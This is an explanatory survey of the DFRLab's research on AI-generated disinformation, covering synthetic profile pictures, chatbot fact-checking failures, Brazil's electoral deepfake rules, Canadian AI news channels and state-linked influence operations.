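# The Atlantic Council DFRLab's research on generative AI, disinformation and elections

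## The DFRLab and how it identifies AI-generated material

The Atlantic Council, an international affairs think tank in Washington, D.C., created the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) in 2016. The lab investigates disinformation and online influence campaigns, and publishes much of its work as case studies on its website. By the lab's account, its first purpose was to analyse disinformation about Russia's invasion of eastern Ukraine and to prove that Russian forces were there by using open sources, which are materials anyone can obtain, such as social media posts, advertisements and website records. The team had first drawn attention by using soldiers' geotagged selfies, which carry the coordinates of where they were taken, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US forensic team helps Facebook battle fake social media*. The Atlantic Council now credits the lab with more than 1,000 investigations.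 Much of what the DFRLab published in the summer and autumn of 2026 dealt with Armenia's June elections and Russian operations in the region.

The Atlantic Council takes money from governments, companies, foundations and individuals. Its *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) lists the US State and Defense Departments and the embassy of the United Arab Emirates among the donors of $1 million or more. The *2023 Honor roll of contributors* (2024) also includes Meta in that band, and lists Google and the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company as giving between $500,000 and $1 million. These lists cover the whole Council and do not show how much reached the lab. Facebook, now Meta, gave to the lab directly in 2018, when the two became partners in monitoring elections.

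Critics have questioned the lab's independence on these grounds. ZNetwork's *Facebook's plan to fight government influence* called the Council's government funding a conflict of interest in the Facebook partnership, which the Atlantic Council had presented as independent monitoring. The journalist Matt Taibbi made a more specific charge in Twitter Files' *New Knowledge, the Global Engagement Center, and State-Sponsored Blacklists* (2023). In 2021 a lab analyst had sent Twitter a list of some 40,000 accounts suspected of promoting Hindu nationalism, and Taibbi found many ordinary Americans on it. He also pointed to the lab's grants from the Global Engagement Center, a US government body set up to counter foreign disinformation. Graham Brookie, the lab's director, replied that those grants had an exclusively international focus, and that the lab never published the list because it lacked confidence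 in the findings. His reply does not explain why the analyst sent the list to Twitter. The episode is also a warning about method, since real people can look like a coordinated network to outside observers.

### Terms, and three questions to keep apart

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video from patterns learned in training data. The lab mostly encounters it in influence operations, which are organised efforts to shape public opinion by deceptive means, such as fake accounts. Fake accounts run under invented identities are called sockpuppets, and they often have synthetic profile pictures. The term "deepfake" is narrower than "AI-generated image" and refers to AI-made or AI-altered media showing a person saying or doing something they did not, like the false videos of politicians that the lab collected during Brazil's 2024 municipal elections.

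An investigator who comes across such material can ask whether it was made with AI, who is behind it, and whether it affected anyone. Each question needs its own evidence. A mangled hand in a portrait can help show how the picture was made, but little else. Attribution means identifying who runs or pays for an operation, with a stated level of confidence, and it often depends on records that outsiders do not have. The lab and others analysed one network in early 2024, but it was Meta and OpenAI that attributed it to the Israeli marketing firm STOIC. The closest thing to a public measure of effect is organic engagement, meaning reactions, comments and shares from real users outside the operation. Engagement measures attention, but not whether anyone changed their opinion or vote.

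### How an image generator makes a face, and what gives it away

The DFRLab's main work on recognising AI-made pictures is *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns*, which Max Rizzuto and a colleague using the pen name Ali Chenrose published in May 2025. They focused on profile pictures, which make an otherwise lifeless account more credible, and compared two generations of AI image technology.

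The older one is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which pairs two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish such pictures from real photographs. Whenever the discriminator correctly identifies a generated picture, the training procedure adjusts the generator to make its later pictures harder to detect. It also adjusts the discriminator to detect them better. After enough rounds, the generator can turn any new set of random numbers into a plausible new face. From 2019, the website ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com used a GAN called StyleGAN to show a different face each time the page was refreshed. Users could not choose what the face would look like.

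StyleGAN2, the version the site later used, was trained on photographs of faces from Flickr, and it generated ordinary faces much better than their surroundings. Glasses were lopsided, earrings had odd textures, collars had impossible shapes, and backgrounds made no sense. In one portrait that the researchers annotated, the teeth and eyes face a different way from the head. A model trained only on portraits probably learns faces better than their surroundings because faces resemble each other far more than clothes and rooms do. Journalists publicised these signs widely, and for a few years careful readers could use them to identify generated portraits.

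Diffusion models removed most of them. In training, such a model learns to remove noise that has been added to pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until an image emerges. The software breaks the user's written prompt into fragments called tokens, and the weight on each token pushes the emerging image towards what the user described. The lab uses "diffusion models" as an umbrella term for tools such as Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion.

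The important change for someone building sockpuppets is greater control over the images. The researchers had Midjourney draw a subject with symmetrical glasses, change the frames, and then remove the glasses. They also placed a subject in front of the Eiffel Tower, Big Ben and the Pyramids. Newer multimodal systems, which draw on several kinds of data to interpret a prompt, supplied more specific details. Asked for a researcher at the DFRLab, Midjourney produced a person in business dress in front of a bank of screens, while ChatGPT-4o added the Atlantic Council's branding, typeface and colours.

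The newer models left flaws of their own:

- Hands sometimes had the wrong number of fingers.
- Lettering came out misspelt. One fake account's picture got the name "Trump" wrong.
- Fabric with a bold repeating pattern lost its regularity, though finely woven cloth usually passed.
- Fence posts and windows were unevenly spaced, as in the fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that went viral in 2023 and that the Russian state outlet RT shared.

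The researchers also describe a general look, with studio lighting, flawless skin, blurred backgrounds and faces like those of professional models. They link it to training data that may over-represent actors and models. This look is a weaker sign than a sixth finger, because a retouched studio portrait of a real person has it too. Occasionally no such judgement is necessary, as with three fake Facebook accounts promoting a pro-Kremlin party in Moldova, whose portraits still had the DALL-E 2 watermark in the corner.

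AI-generated images are not always meant to pass for photographs. After protests in Kenya in 2024, the lab found AI-generated images of young protesters carrying Russian flags, which its researchers judged were not intended to look real. The images illustrated a smear, and identifying them as AI-generated would have done little to refute it.

### The COP28 accounts: what a shared style can prove

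Before COP28, the United Nations climate summit held in the UAE in late 2023, a network of inauthentic accounts on X promoted the summit's president, Sultan Al Jaber. Some accounts had GAN-generated faces. Others had pictures that appeared to come from newer tools and closely resembled each other. Several showed a woman in front of a landmark, in the same composition. One pair shared UAE landmarks and details such as mugs, and another pair shared landmarks and crowds. The researchers suspected that somebody had used the same prompt repeatedly.

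To examine this, the DFRLab wrote a template, "Image of a(n) [insert nationality] woman standing in front of a monument", and ran it through several popular image generators with different nationalities filled in. The models tended to treat nationality as location and put each woman in front of a famous sight in her country. Changing one word in a template is therefore enough to quickly produce a set of pictures like the set on X.

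The strength of the resemblance as evidence depends on how likely pictures this similar would be with a common source and how likely they would be without one. The experiment shows that the first probability is high, but it also gives some reason to think that the second is not very low. If the models produce a landmark whenever a prompt mentions a nationality and a monument, strangers typing similar prompts will get similar pictures. On this reasoning, the mugs are better evidence than the monuments, because nothing in such a prompt calls for a mug. A stronger test would have taken AI-made profile pictures from unrelated accounts and counted how often two of them match as closely. The DFRLab researchers wrote that the shared theme "strengthens the hypothesis" of a common source, and that the experiment may offer limited insight.

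A shared prompt would not identify an operator either, since one person can make a batch of portraits and give or sell it to another. Middle East Eye's *Cop28* reported on what may or may not be the same network. The BBC journalist Marco Silva had found more than 100 accounts, apparently run by young women interested in travel and hijab fashion, that had posted over 500 times in favour of the summit and Al Jaber. Silva saw signs of coordination but could not tell who ran the accounts, and the UAE and the summit's organisers denied involvement. Al Jaber was also chief executive of the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company, one of the Council's larger donors that year. The lab's publication on the subject is weak evidence against the idea that donors are off limits, though the lab accused no one by name.

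The researchers wrote that it was not yet clear how users respond to AI-generated images, and that few cases had reached a large audience.

### From looking at the picture to asking a chatbot

The flaws listed above date from 2025 and are a poor guide to newer pictures, so a clean hand or a correctly spelt sign is no longer evidence that a picture is real. The researchers noted even then that ChatGPT-4o was getting better at lettering. In August 2026, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that text in fake images had become "super convincing", though it was perhaps a giveaway a couple of years earlier.

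Many people now ask a chatbot instead, and the lab studied this early. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok, the chatbot built into X, during the first days of the conflict in June 2025. From some 450,000 posts that Grok published from 12 to 15 June, the researchers collected those in English, Arabic and Spanish, then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to pick out the nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Almost half of these concerned misinformation and verification, so users were treating Grok as a fact-checker.

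The DFRLab looked most closely at one AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, which had more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before X displayed a community note (a correction written by users) under the post, 31 per cent of the replies confirmed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. The figure rises to 34 per cent if it includes replies that accepted the damage but placed it at another airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the strike within the same minute. Some replies claimed that text in the video read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", but the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

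Once the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times in calling the video inauthentic, though a few replies still called the footage real. Grok seems to have improved because it read a human correction, not because it analysed the video better. It also called a fake clip of collapsing buildings authentic, based on real reports by CNN and others about strikes on Israel. It did better with a text rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli asset, consistently saying in more than 170 replies that the claim could not be verified. The 31 per cent figure comes from one video and is not Grok's general error rate. The DFRLab researchers did not measure what the people who asked Grok went on to believe.

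Grok was still unreliable when war resumed in 2026. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* described the problem in March, and ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok missed some fakes but also gave accurate answers that cited professional fact-checkers.

Other chatbots have much the same weakness. In a test by NewsGuard, a company that analyses news reliability, Grok failed to recognise 95 per cent of videos made with OpenAI's Sora, ChatGPT 92.5 per cent and Gemini 78 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a broader study that the Brennan Center ran between February and August 2026. Its staff used AI tools to produce false election material, then asked chatbots whether it was authentic.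 Most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the item themselves. Written fact-checks did not reliably help. Several models gave Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, false answers about fake content both before and after it had published on the claims. These tests all used tools available to ordinary users, and a trained investigator with specialist tools may well do better.

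### Labels attached at the source

Lawmakers have turned to provenance, meaning information about a file's origin that the generator attaches when it makes the file. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the act's two main requirements are that companies add provenance disclosures to the images, video and audio their systems generate, and that they offer a tool for detecting them. New requirements under the European Union's AI Act began the same day.

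Early compliance was patchy. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, a test run with the human rights group WITNESS, found no dedicated public detector at seven of thirteen providers. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator. Companies also do not have to make their labels readable by other companies' software, so ChatGPT may be unable to detect a label that Google has attached. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, reports that most chatbots do not look for the labels. Norden told Hendrix that Gemini was an exception, and that after 2 August it began to read the metadata, identified more AI images, and described what it had found without claiming certainty. In an earlier NewsGuard test, Gemini recognised all five images from Google's own generator, even with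 the watermarks removed.

A label is much better evidence of AI origin than a visual oddity such as a strange collar, provided the label survives and someone reads it. A missing label shows very little, because people who want to deceive can choose tools that don't add one. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* raises this problem and also the opposite one, that people dismiss real images as synthetic. A politician caught on a genuine recording can benefit from that doubt by claiming the recording is AI-generated, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

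## Monitoring AI-generated political content in Brazil and on YouTube

Brazil required labels on AI-made campaign material more than two years before California's law took effect. The Superior Electoral Court, which organises and monitors Brazilian elections, approved rules on AI in February 2024, before that October's elections for mayors and councillors in 5,568 municipalities. DFRLab's *Regulating the use of AI for Brazilian elections* describes the rules in detail. A campaign that used AI to create or alter images or sound had to say so prominently and name the technology. It did not have to label improvements in picture or sound quality, logos and similar graphics, or the customary montages that put a candidate and supporters in one photograph.

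The court treated deepfakes more severely, banning synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice to harm or favour a candidacy, even with that person's consent. The court could remove an offending candidate from the ballot.

These rules applied to campaigns, while people with no link to a campaign who made fakes were subject to ordinary civil and criminal law. Platforms had to remove disinformation without waiting for a court order, and those that sold political advertising had to keep a searchable public archive of it. Google said it could not meet the archive requirement and stopped taking election ads in Brazil in May 2024. The resolution did not define "disinformative content" or specify how to check compliance, so enforcement depended heavily on whether outsiders could find violations.

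### Searching for deepfakes by name

From 1 June to 15 August 2024, before the official campaign began, DFRLab and NetLab UFRJ, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, tested several ways of finding electoral deepfakes. The lab's *The challenges of identifying deepfakes ahead of the 2024 Brazil election* reports the results. The researchers had no reliable way to scan whole platforms for synthetic media and assumed that people who make deceptive fakes do not announce them, so they searched for other people talking about fakes.

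The researchers began with 58,271 threads from 815 official profiles of people planning to run for mayor in the state capitals. A search for "deepfake" and "deep fake" returned one result, a video of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva running away from a group of men. Kim Kataguiri, who hoped to run in São Paulo, had posted it as a joke and told his followers it was a deepfake. "Artificial intelligence" returned 45 more posts, mostly news items or proposals to use AI in city government. In one, a candidate in Macapá warned that audio clips imitating his voice were circulating.

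The researchers also searched 1,588 public WhatsApp groups and channels and 854 public Telegram groups, and found no electoral deepfakes. Messages containing the word "deepfake" were about cases abroad or the dangers of the technology, or wrongly called genuine material fake. Searches for phrases such as "made by AI" worked no better. Meta's public ad archive had no filter for AI labels.

Google Alerts, a service that notifies users when new web pages mention chosen words, turned up sixteen cases reported on news sites and blogs. According to those reports, most of the fakes had circulated in WhatsApp groups, and the victims themselves had usually identified them. In nine cases the victims took legal action.

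So the search missed some fakes on WhatsApp. One reason is that it covered few voters. The researchers could join only public groups, and these had 47,851 subscribers between them, fewer than one for every 3,000 voters. The other reason is that a keyword search matches only text. A cloned voice won't match "deepfake" unless someone types the word alongside the recording, and a listener who believes the recording has no reason to. An empty result could therefore mean either that there were no deepfakes or that there were many and everyone believed them.

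NetLab UFRJ's *Lessons from the pre-campaign* (2024) adds that many platforms do not let researchers collect comments, where users might point out a fake. It also suggests that the search may have come too early, since official campaigning only began on 16 August.

### Seventy-eight confirmed or alleged cases

Beatriz Farrugia reports the full study in DFRLab's *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections*. It ran from 1 May to 27 October, the day of the runoff. The lab again looked for people discussing deepfakes, using news alerts, candidates' profiles, posts on X, Facebook and Instagram, and 290 political WhatsApp groups. It found 78 confirmed or alleged cases in 67 cities, and 65 of the cases targeted candidates for mayor.

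| Tactic | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accusations of crime or misconduct | 27 | Audio of a candidate in Ribeirão Pires apparently admitting that he tampered with a poll |
| Faked journalists and news reports | 10 | The news anchor William Bonner promoting a candidate in Itapecuru Mirim |
| False information about political events | 8 | A candidate in Monsenhor Gil apparently misleading voters about how to fill in the ballot |
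| Satire and humour | 8 | A Salvador candidate's own videos of himself dancing to his jingles |
| Pornography | 5 | Fake sexual images of women running for office |
| Use of Lula or former president Jair Bolsonaro | 4 | Bolsonaro endorsing a São Paulo candidate whom he did not support |

One further case was a scam. In the remaining fifteen, the lab could not obtain the material to analyse it.

Video was the most common format, with 48 cases, followed by 17 audio clips and six images. The researchers could not confirm the format of the other seven. WhatsApp was the main platform in 25 cases, Instagram in 13, TikTok in three, X in two and YouTube in one. This ranking is based on only 44 cases, little more than half the total. Brazil blocked X for part of the campaign, which may help explain the low number for X.

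The figure of 78 includes unconfirmed allegations and omits any deepfake that nobody publicly called a fake, so the true number could be lower or far higher. The study also did not measure how much political content was circulating in total, so the figure is not an estimate of prevalence.

The same selection affects the mix of tactics. Victims or others had reported 49 of the cases to the authorities, and a candidate falsely accused of bribery has much more reason to complain than one shown dancing in a fake video. Only eight cases were satirical. According to The Brazilian Report, however, a Getulio Vargas Foundation study found that most AI-generated content that became popular in 2024 was satirical and easy to identify. Both findings can be true, since the DFRLab mostly collected disputes and the foundation looked at what became popular.

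The study contains little information about reach. One post on X with two sexualised images of a São Paulo candidate had 2,200 likes and 138 shares when the researchers looked at it. No comparable public count exists for material shared on WhatsApp.

### A disputed recording and a crude montage

Shortly before the runoff in Fortaleza, an audio clip circulated on WhatsApp in which a voice that sounded like the candidate André Fernandes discussed paying pastors and community leaders for votes. Fernandes called it a deepfake and accused his opponent, Evandro Leitão, of making it, but had offered no evidence when the DFRLab published its study. Projeto Comprova, a fact-checking organisation, had submitted the clip to experts and detection tools, with inconclusive results. On the day of the vote, the fact-checkers at Aos Fatos (2024) rated the claim that Fernandes had proved the audio was AI-generated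 as "not credible".

The lab uses the case to illustrate the liar's dividend. Strictly, the term applies only if the recording is genuine, and nobody has established that. The case still shows that a candidate can easily suggest a recording is AI-generated, and that experts may be unable to settle the question before people vote. An honest candidate whose voice has been cloned may be equally unable to prove it.

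Another video from the same contest led to a clearer result. In the Superior Electoral Court's *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), the judges upheld a R$15,000 fine against Leitão for a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to support him. They held that the ban applies without proof that the video could mislead voters. That makes the rule easier to enforce against jokes and obvious fakes, but it does not help with the Fortaleza audio, where the question is whether the recording was faked at all.

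Courts also mislabelled ordinary edits. In Gravataí, in southern Brazil, a council candidate posted a picture that put the heads of a mayoral candidate and his running mate on clowns' bodies, alongside criticism of the local health service. The two men told the electoral court that the picture was a deepfake and asked it to remove the council candidate from the ballot. In a preliminary decision, a judge agreed that it was a deepfake and ordered the council candidate to take it down. A second judge later called it "not a deepfake, but rather a crude montage". The ban on deepfakes, as worded, covered only audio and video, so a still picture would seem to fall outside it even if made with AI.

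The confusion also affects the count of 78, because the study relied on what candidates, journalists and judges called a deepfake. The researchers found that several supposed deepfakes were made with ordinary editing tools.

The electoral court returned to the definition in September 2026. An AI-generated likeness of Jair Bolsonaro, who was in prison, had urged a party convention to support his son Flávio's campaign for president. According to AP's *Brazil’s electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026), the judges voted 4–3 not to punish Flávio, because the convention was a private event held before his candidacy was official. They also voted 5–2 to define a deepfake in political advertising as synthetic content, produced or altered with AI "or equivalent technology", that has a degree of realism. A crude clown montage would probably not qualify, but judges still have to decide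 how much realism the definition requires.

### Who monitored Brazil in 2026

Brazil voted for president in October 2026 under stricter rules, which the court had updated in March. The rules now barred AI tools from recommending candidates, according to ORF America's *Brazil’s Ambitious AI Electoral Framework Confronts a Test*. They also banned AI-generated content on social media from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Election A.I. Rules Tighten but Leave Key Gaps*, though private messaging apps remained a grey area. That gap matters because many of the 2024 cases came from WhatsApp.

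The DFRLab's publication lists up to early November 2026 include no study of this election, but Brazilian organisations monitored it. Agência Brasil's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026) reports that the fact-checking agency Lupa collected 314 suspicious items between 16 and 26 August and confirmed the use of AI in 282 of them. Thirty-seven were unlabelled posts on the official accounts of candidates and parties, which have a clear duty to disclose. By early October Lupa had 920 items, including 554 deepfakes, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026). The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026) reports that the count reached 1,423 the day before the runoff and that 54 per cent had no label.

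The counts of 78 and 1,423 do not establish an eighteenfold rise, because the first comes from local elections and includes unconfirmed allegations, while the second comes from a national campaign in which Lupa checked suspicious posts for AI. Lupa's count does not measure prevalence, but it gives stronger evidence on compliance because it shows official accounts breaking the labelling rule.

A second Brazilian project found a very different mix of content from the DFRLab's. Balduino (2026), in *Flávio e PL lideram uso indevido de IA, diz observatório*, reports that the Observatório IA nas Eleições, run by two Brazilian research organisations, examined 413 AI-made political items from January to mid-August and classed 250, about 60 per cent, as satire. The tools and the election had changed since 2024, but some of the difference is probably because the Observatório looked for AI content directly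 instead of waiting for a complaint.

### Canada's 2025 election

Estimating prevalence requires a sample that does not depend on complaints. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic detector on material from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and found that 5.9 per cent of election-related images were deepfakes. Most were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, and the harmful ones received 0.1 per cent of all views on X. Realistic fabrications were less common but attracted more engagement. The percentage depends on the detector's accuracy. If the detector wrongly flagged one genuine image in a hundred, those errors would account for nearly one of the 5.9 percentage points. The study did not cover Facebook or YouTube, where the DFRLab found much of its Canadian material.

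DFRLab worked on Canada's 2025 election as a member of the Canadian Digital Media Research Network. The lab's *How social media shaped the 2025 Canadian election* (2025) describes a campaign that imitated Canadian news sites to lure people into cryptocurrency scams. The network found seven deepfakes that showed Mark Carney, the Liberal leader who became prime minister, in fake interviews with the broadcasters CBC or CTV. Meta had blocked real news for Canadian users since a 2023 dispute over payments to publishers, so the imitations had less competition on Facebook. Most of the scam ads were classed as non-political, which made them hard to find in Meta's archive. Investigators often came across them in their own feeds.

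This is one of the few cases with evidence from the audience. A quarter of the Canadians surveyed had seen content from the fraudulent news organisations, and 59 per cent of those said they had recognised it as fake at once. About a tenth of all respondents therefore saw it and did not report recognising it immediately. Some of them may have recognised it later, and some of those who reported recognising it at once may not have done so. The survey did not establish any effect on votes.

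The lab found less evidence of AI among automated accounts. DFRLab's *Bot-like activity targets Canadian political parties and their leaders ahead of election* (2025) began with 329,598 accounts that had interacted with parties and their leaders on X, and used measures such as reply speed and posting volume to choose 150 to inspect closely. Two accounts posted the same text with a space before the punctuation marks. Older language models sometimes produced this spacing, but people also type that way. The accounts mainly spread pictures that others had made, and the researchers saw no clear signs of coordination.

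DFRLab's largest Canadian find came after the vote, when *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada*, published in July 2025, identified 42 YouTube channels that posed as Canadian news outlets. The researchers sorted 771 videos by title and found that recounts in close races were the most frequent subject. Other videos promoted Alberta's separation or described surging support for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. The videos had more than five million views before YouTube removed most of the channels. If that total refers to the 771 videos, they averaged about 6,500 views each, though one reached 220,000.

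Twenty-three videos cast doubt on the electoral process. Some claimed an unexplained surge in advance votes for the Liberals in Halton Hills, but Elections Canada did not publish advance votes by party. Seventeen alleged that ballots were missing in Vancouver South or that it had more ballots than registered voters. That district had been redrawn and renamed by 2025, and the lab found no reports of such problems in its successor.

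The researchers suggest that the AI writing the scripts may have invented the incident. A language model produces likely continuations of a text, and one trained largely on older material could easily use the old district name and add details that fit a story about fraud. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since a careless human writer could do the same. If it is correct, a channel can spread a false accusation of fraud without anyone deciding to make one.

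Only about 3 per cent of the videos cast doubt on the electoral process, so the "election fraud" in the title applies to few of them. The videos added to existing rumours, such as the claim that poll workers had taken ballot boxes home. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election* concluded that neither the integrity nor the outcome of the election had been compromised.

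### AI slop as a business

The Canadian channels are AI slop, which is low-effort content mass-produced with AI, usually to earn views or advertising money. Software can write the script, read it aloud and supply the pictures, so each additional video costs very little to make. An operator can publish hundreds, let most fail and profit from the few that YouTube recommends widely. The DFRLab found similar channels aimed at the United States, Britain, Germany and Italy, and noted that creators expect Western audiences to bring in more advertising revenue.

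Politics suits this business because a tense recount creates immediate demand for news. The lab found that the scripts portrayed Carney less favourably than Poilievre or Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith. That could reflect the operators' politics or what their viewers clicked on. Three channels also used nearly the same script for a video about Carney in tears. The researchers saw "a degree of coordination" in such overlaps, but operators also have good reason to copy a competitor's successful video.

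YouTube announced that from 15 July 2025 it would better identify mass-produced and repetitious content in its partner programme, through which creators earn money, but such content continued to appear. In March 2026 DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* described 26 channels in English and Russian that mixed real news about the war in Ukraine and other conflicts with invented events. One of them, Expert News, falsely reported on 2 January that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. Five channels had synthetic newsreaders. At least one left a language model's suggestions for further edits in its video descriptions, which is stronger evidence of AI than the spacing errors on X.

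The evidence of common control is also stronger than in Canada. Some videos on one channel still carried another channel's branding, and eight channels stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together. Several channels switched from covering Armenia and Azerbaijan to covering Ukraine, and some later turned to Iran. News events could explain part of that shift, but they don't explain why the channels paused together.

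The figure in the title needs more caution. The 26 channels had more than 1.8 billion views over their lifetimes, and a single channel accounted for over a billion of them. The oldest account dates from 2007, and the researchers think some older channels were ordinary until someone turned them into content farms in 2025. Their totals would therefore include views of earlier videos. The lab gives no separate view count for the AI-generated videos, which would be needed to measure their reach. The Canadian total of five million is far smaller but more informative, because it refers to the videos themselves.

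| | Canadian channels | War-coverage channels |
|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Channels | 42 | 26 |
| Views reported | Over 5 million, for the videos | Over 1.8 billion, for the channels' lifetimes |
| Status at publication | YouTube had suspended most | 23 still active |
| State sponsor identified | No | No |

A desire for profit could by itself explain both sets of channels, but the lab could not confirm that motive for the war coverage. The researchers saw advertisements on the videos but could not tell whether the channels' owners received any of the revenue. The channels could have changed subjects to follow their audience's interests or because a paying client told them to. YouTube's account and payment records could help distinguish between these explanations, but outside researchers cannot see them.

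## Campaigns linked to states, and propaganda in AI training data

The lab investigated the STOIC network twice in early 2024, before Meta and OpenAI named the Israeli firm behind it. In February it found more than 130 suspicious X accounts amplifying allegations that UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, employed members of Hamas, according to DFRLab's *Suspicious accounts on X amplify allegations against UNRWA* (2024). In March it found a campaign on X, Facebook and Instagram that targeted Canadians with Islamophobic content. Meta then removed more than 500 Facebook accounts, 11 pages, one group and 32 Instagram accounts. OpenAI found that the network had used its tools to create content, according to DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (2024).

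The New York Times, Haaretz and the Israeli group FakeReporter reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had funded the campaign, which the minister, Amichai Chikli, denied. Michigan Public (2024) describes source code for the campaign's websites that mentioned STOIC's internet domain and a user whose name resembled a co-founder's. That evidence points to the firm, so the claim about the ministry depends on the journalists' other reporting. The lab's 2025 article on AI-generated media calls the campaign "attributed to the Israeli government", although neither Meta nor OpenAI had concluded that the government was behind it.

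The operators used AI to generate faces and apparently some of the comments. The accounts that targeted US and Canadian politicians had GAN-generated portraits. Another operation, which DFRLab considered likely tied to the same group, used more than 100 accounts with faces made by diffusion models. Some of the male faces appeared on several accounts with slight variations. Midjourney generates four images at a time, so the researchers reasoned that a face found on two or three accounts might also be on accounts they had not found. Marc Owen Jones, a researcher who studied the network, told CyberScoop that companies sell such services as cutting-edge but produce "fairly generic content". Meta's removal figures measure how much the operators built but give little indication of how many people they reached.

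In November 2024 the lab described a later network of pro-Israel sockpuppets with the same kind of studio-quality portraits as STOIC's. It said it did not know whether these accounts were linked to STOIC, but by May 2025 it had concluded that they were not.

### Better pictures, same small audience

Spamouflage is a long-running influence operation linked to China. In April 2026, DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* identified 90 Facebook profiles and 13 Instagram profiles trying to discredit the vote in which Tibetans abroad would choose a 45-seat parliament. They most often attacked Penpa Tsering, the exile government's re-elected leader, as corrupt and power-hungry.

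The lab was highly confident that these profiles belonged to Spamouflage. Some had taken part in a Spamouflage campaign against Tsering in July 2022, and some posted the same AI-generated images as the operation's accounts on X. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, had already found Spamouflage targeting the Tibetan elections on X and Tumblr. This is good evidence that the accounts are part of the same operation, but it does not show which Chinese body or contractor runs them.

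The pictures from 2026 look much better than those from 2022, and the lab thinks the operators probably had no access to AI images then. Despite the improvement, almost nobody outside the network responded to the newer pictures. One post had more than 300 shares but no organic engagement. Another, in a Tibetan Facebook group, did start a discussion, but it was an exception. The lab suggests the operators failed because they used ordinary profiles with few followers instead of established pages.

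### France and Armenia

DFRLab's *Operation targets French snap elections using AI-generated content* (2024) examined franceencolere.fr ("France in anger"), a French website that took articles from real newspapers and used a language model to slant them. At least 237 articles still contained text from the prompts, usually a request for "a conservative stance against the Macron administration". In some cases the model had evidently failed to rewrite anything, and the site published the request together with the stolen article.

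Successful rewrites are harder to count because they don't contain the prompt. Of the 52 articles the lab found that cited French news outlets, 14 contained the prompt, and the model appeared to have rewritten the other 38 successfully. Most of the articles with the prompt date from February and March 2024, before President Emmanuel Macron called the snap election in June, so the operators did not make them for that vote. For the election, the operators made a fake website that imitated Macron's party and promised €100 to people who voted for the party's candidates.

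The lab thought the campaign could be the work of CopyCop, a Russia-linked network of fake news sites written with language models. The security company Recorded Future had reached the same view days earlier in *Sombres Influences* (2024). The best evidence is that most of the site's 5,486 articles came from a defunct website that Recorded Future had already tied to a Russian operation. A Cyrillic letter in the fake party site's code is weaker evidence. The lab also noted that a banner's time zone, GMT+2, matched the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, but called this speculative. Paris is also on GMT+2 in June, so the match is very weak evidence. The study gives no audience figures for either site.

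Storm-1516 has the largest audience figure in these cases, though the lab documented only minor use of AI by the operation in Armenia. Microsoft describes Storm-1516 as a likely offshoot of Russia's Internet Research Agency. *All operations on Armenia* (Bodnar and Simona N., 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reports that a German intelligence assessment ties it to Russian military intelligence. The operation spreads invented scandals, many about Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan.

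DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) measured 15 of 45 campaigns on X and counted 149.5 million views on 475 posts. Those posts had 175,781 interactions, about one for every 850 views. 91 per cent of the posts were in English, and only two campaigns included any in Armenian, so few of the viewers can have been Armenian voters. The lab also had moderate confidence that some of the accounts may have been paid to post.

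The evidence of AI use comes from three of Storm-1516's fake news sites, where otherwise fluent Armenian articles contained stray Russian words, including Russian stems with Armenian grammatical endings. A person writing in Armenian would be unlikely to make these errors, but a faulty translation program might. The study first calls automated translation "suspected rather than confirmed", then treats it as confirmed in its conclusion. The evidence better supports the cautious wording. Even if automated translation were confirmed, the 149.5 million views would not measure AI's reach. More than half of the stories first appeared in established Turkish media, although the lab did not show that those outlets were knowingly involved.

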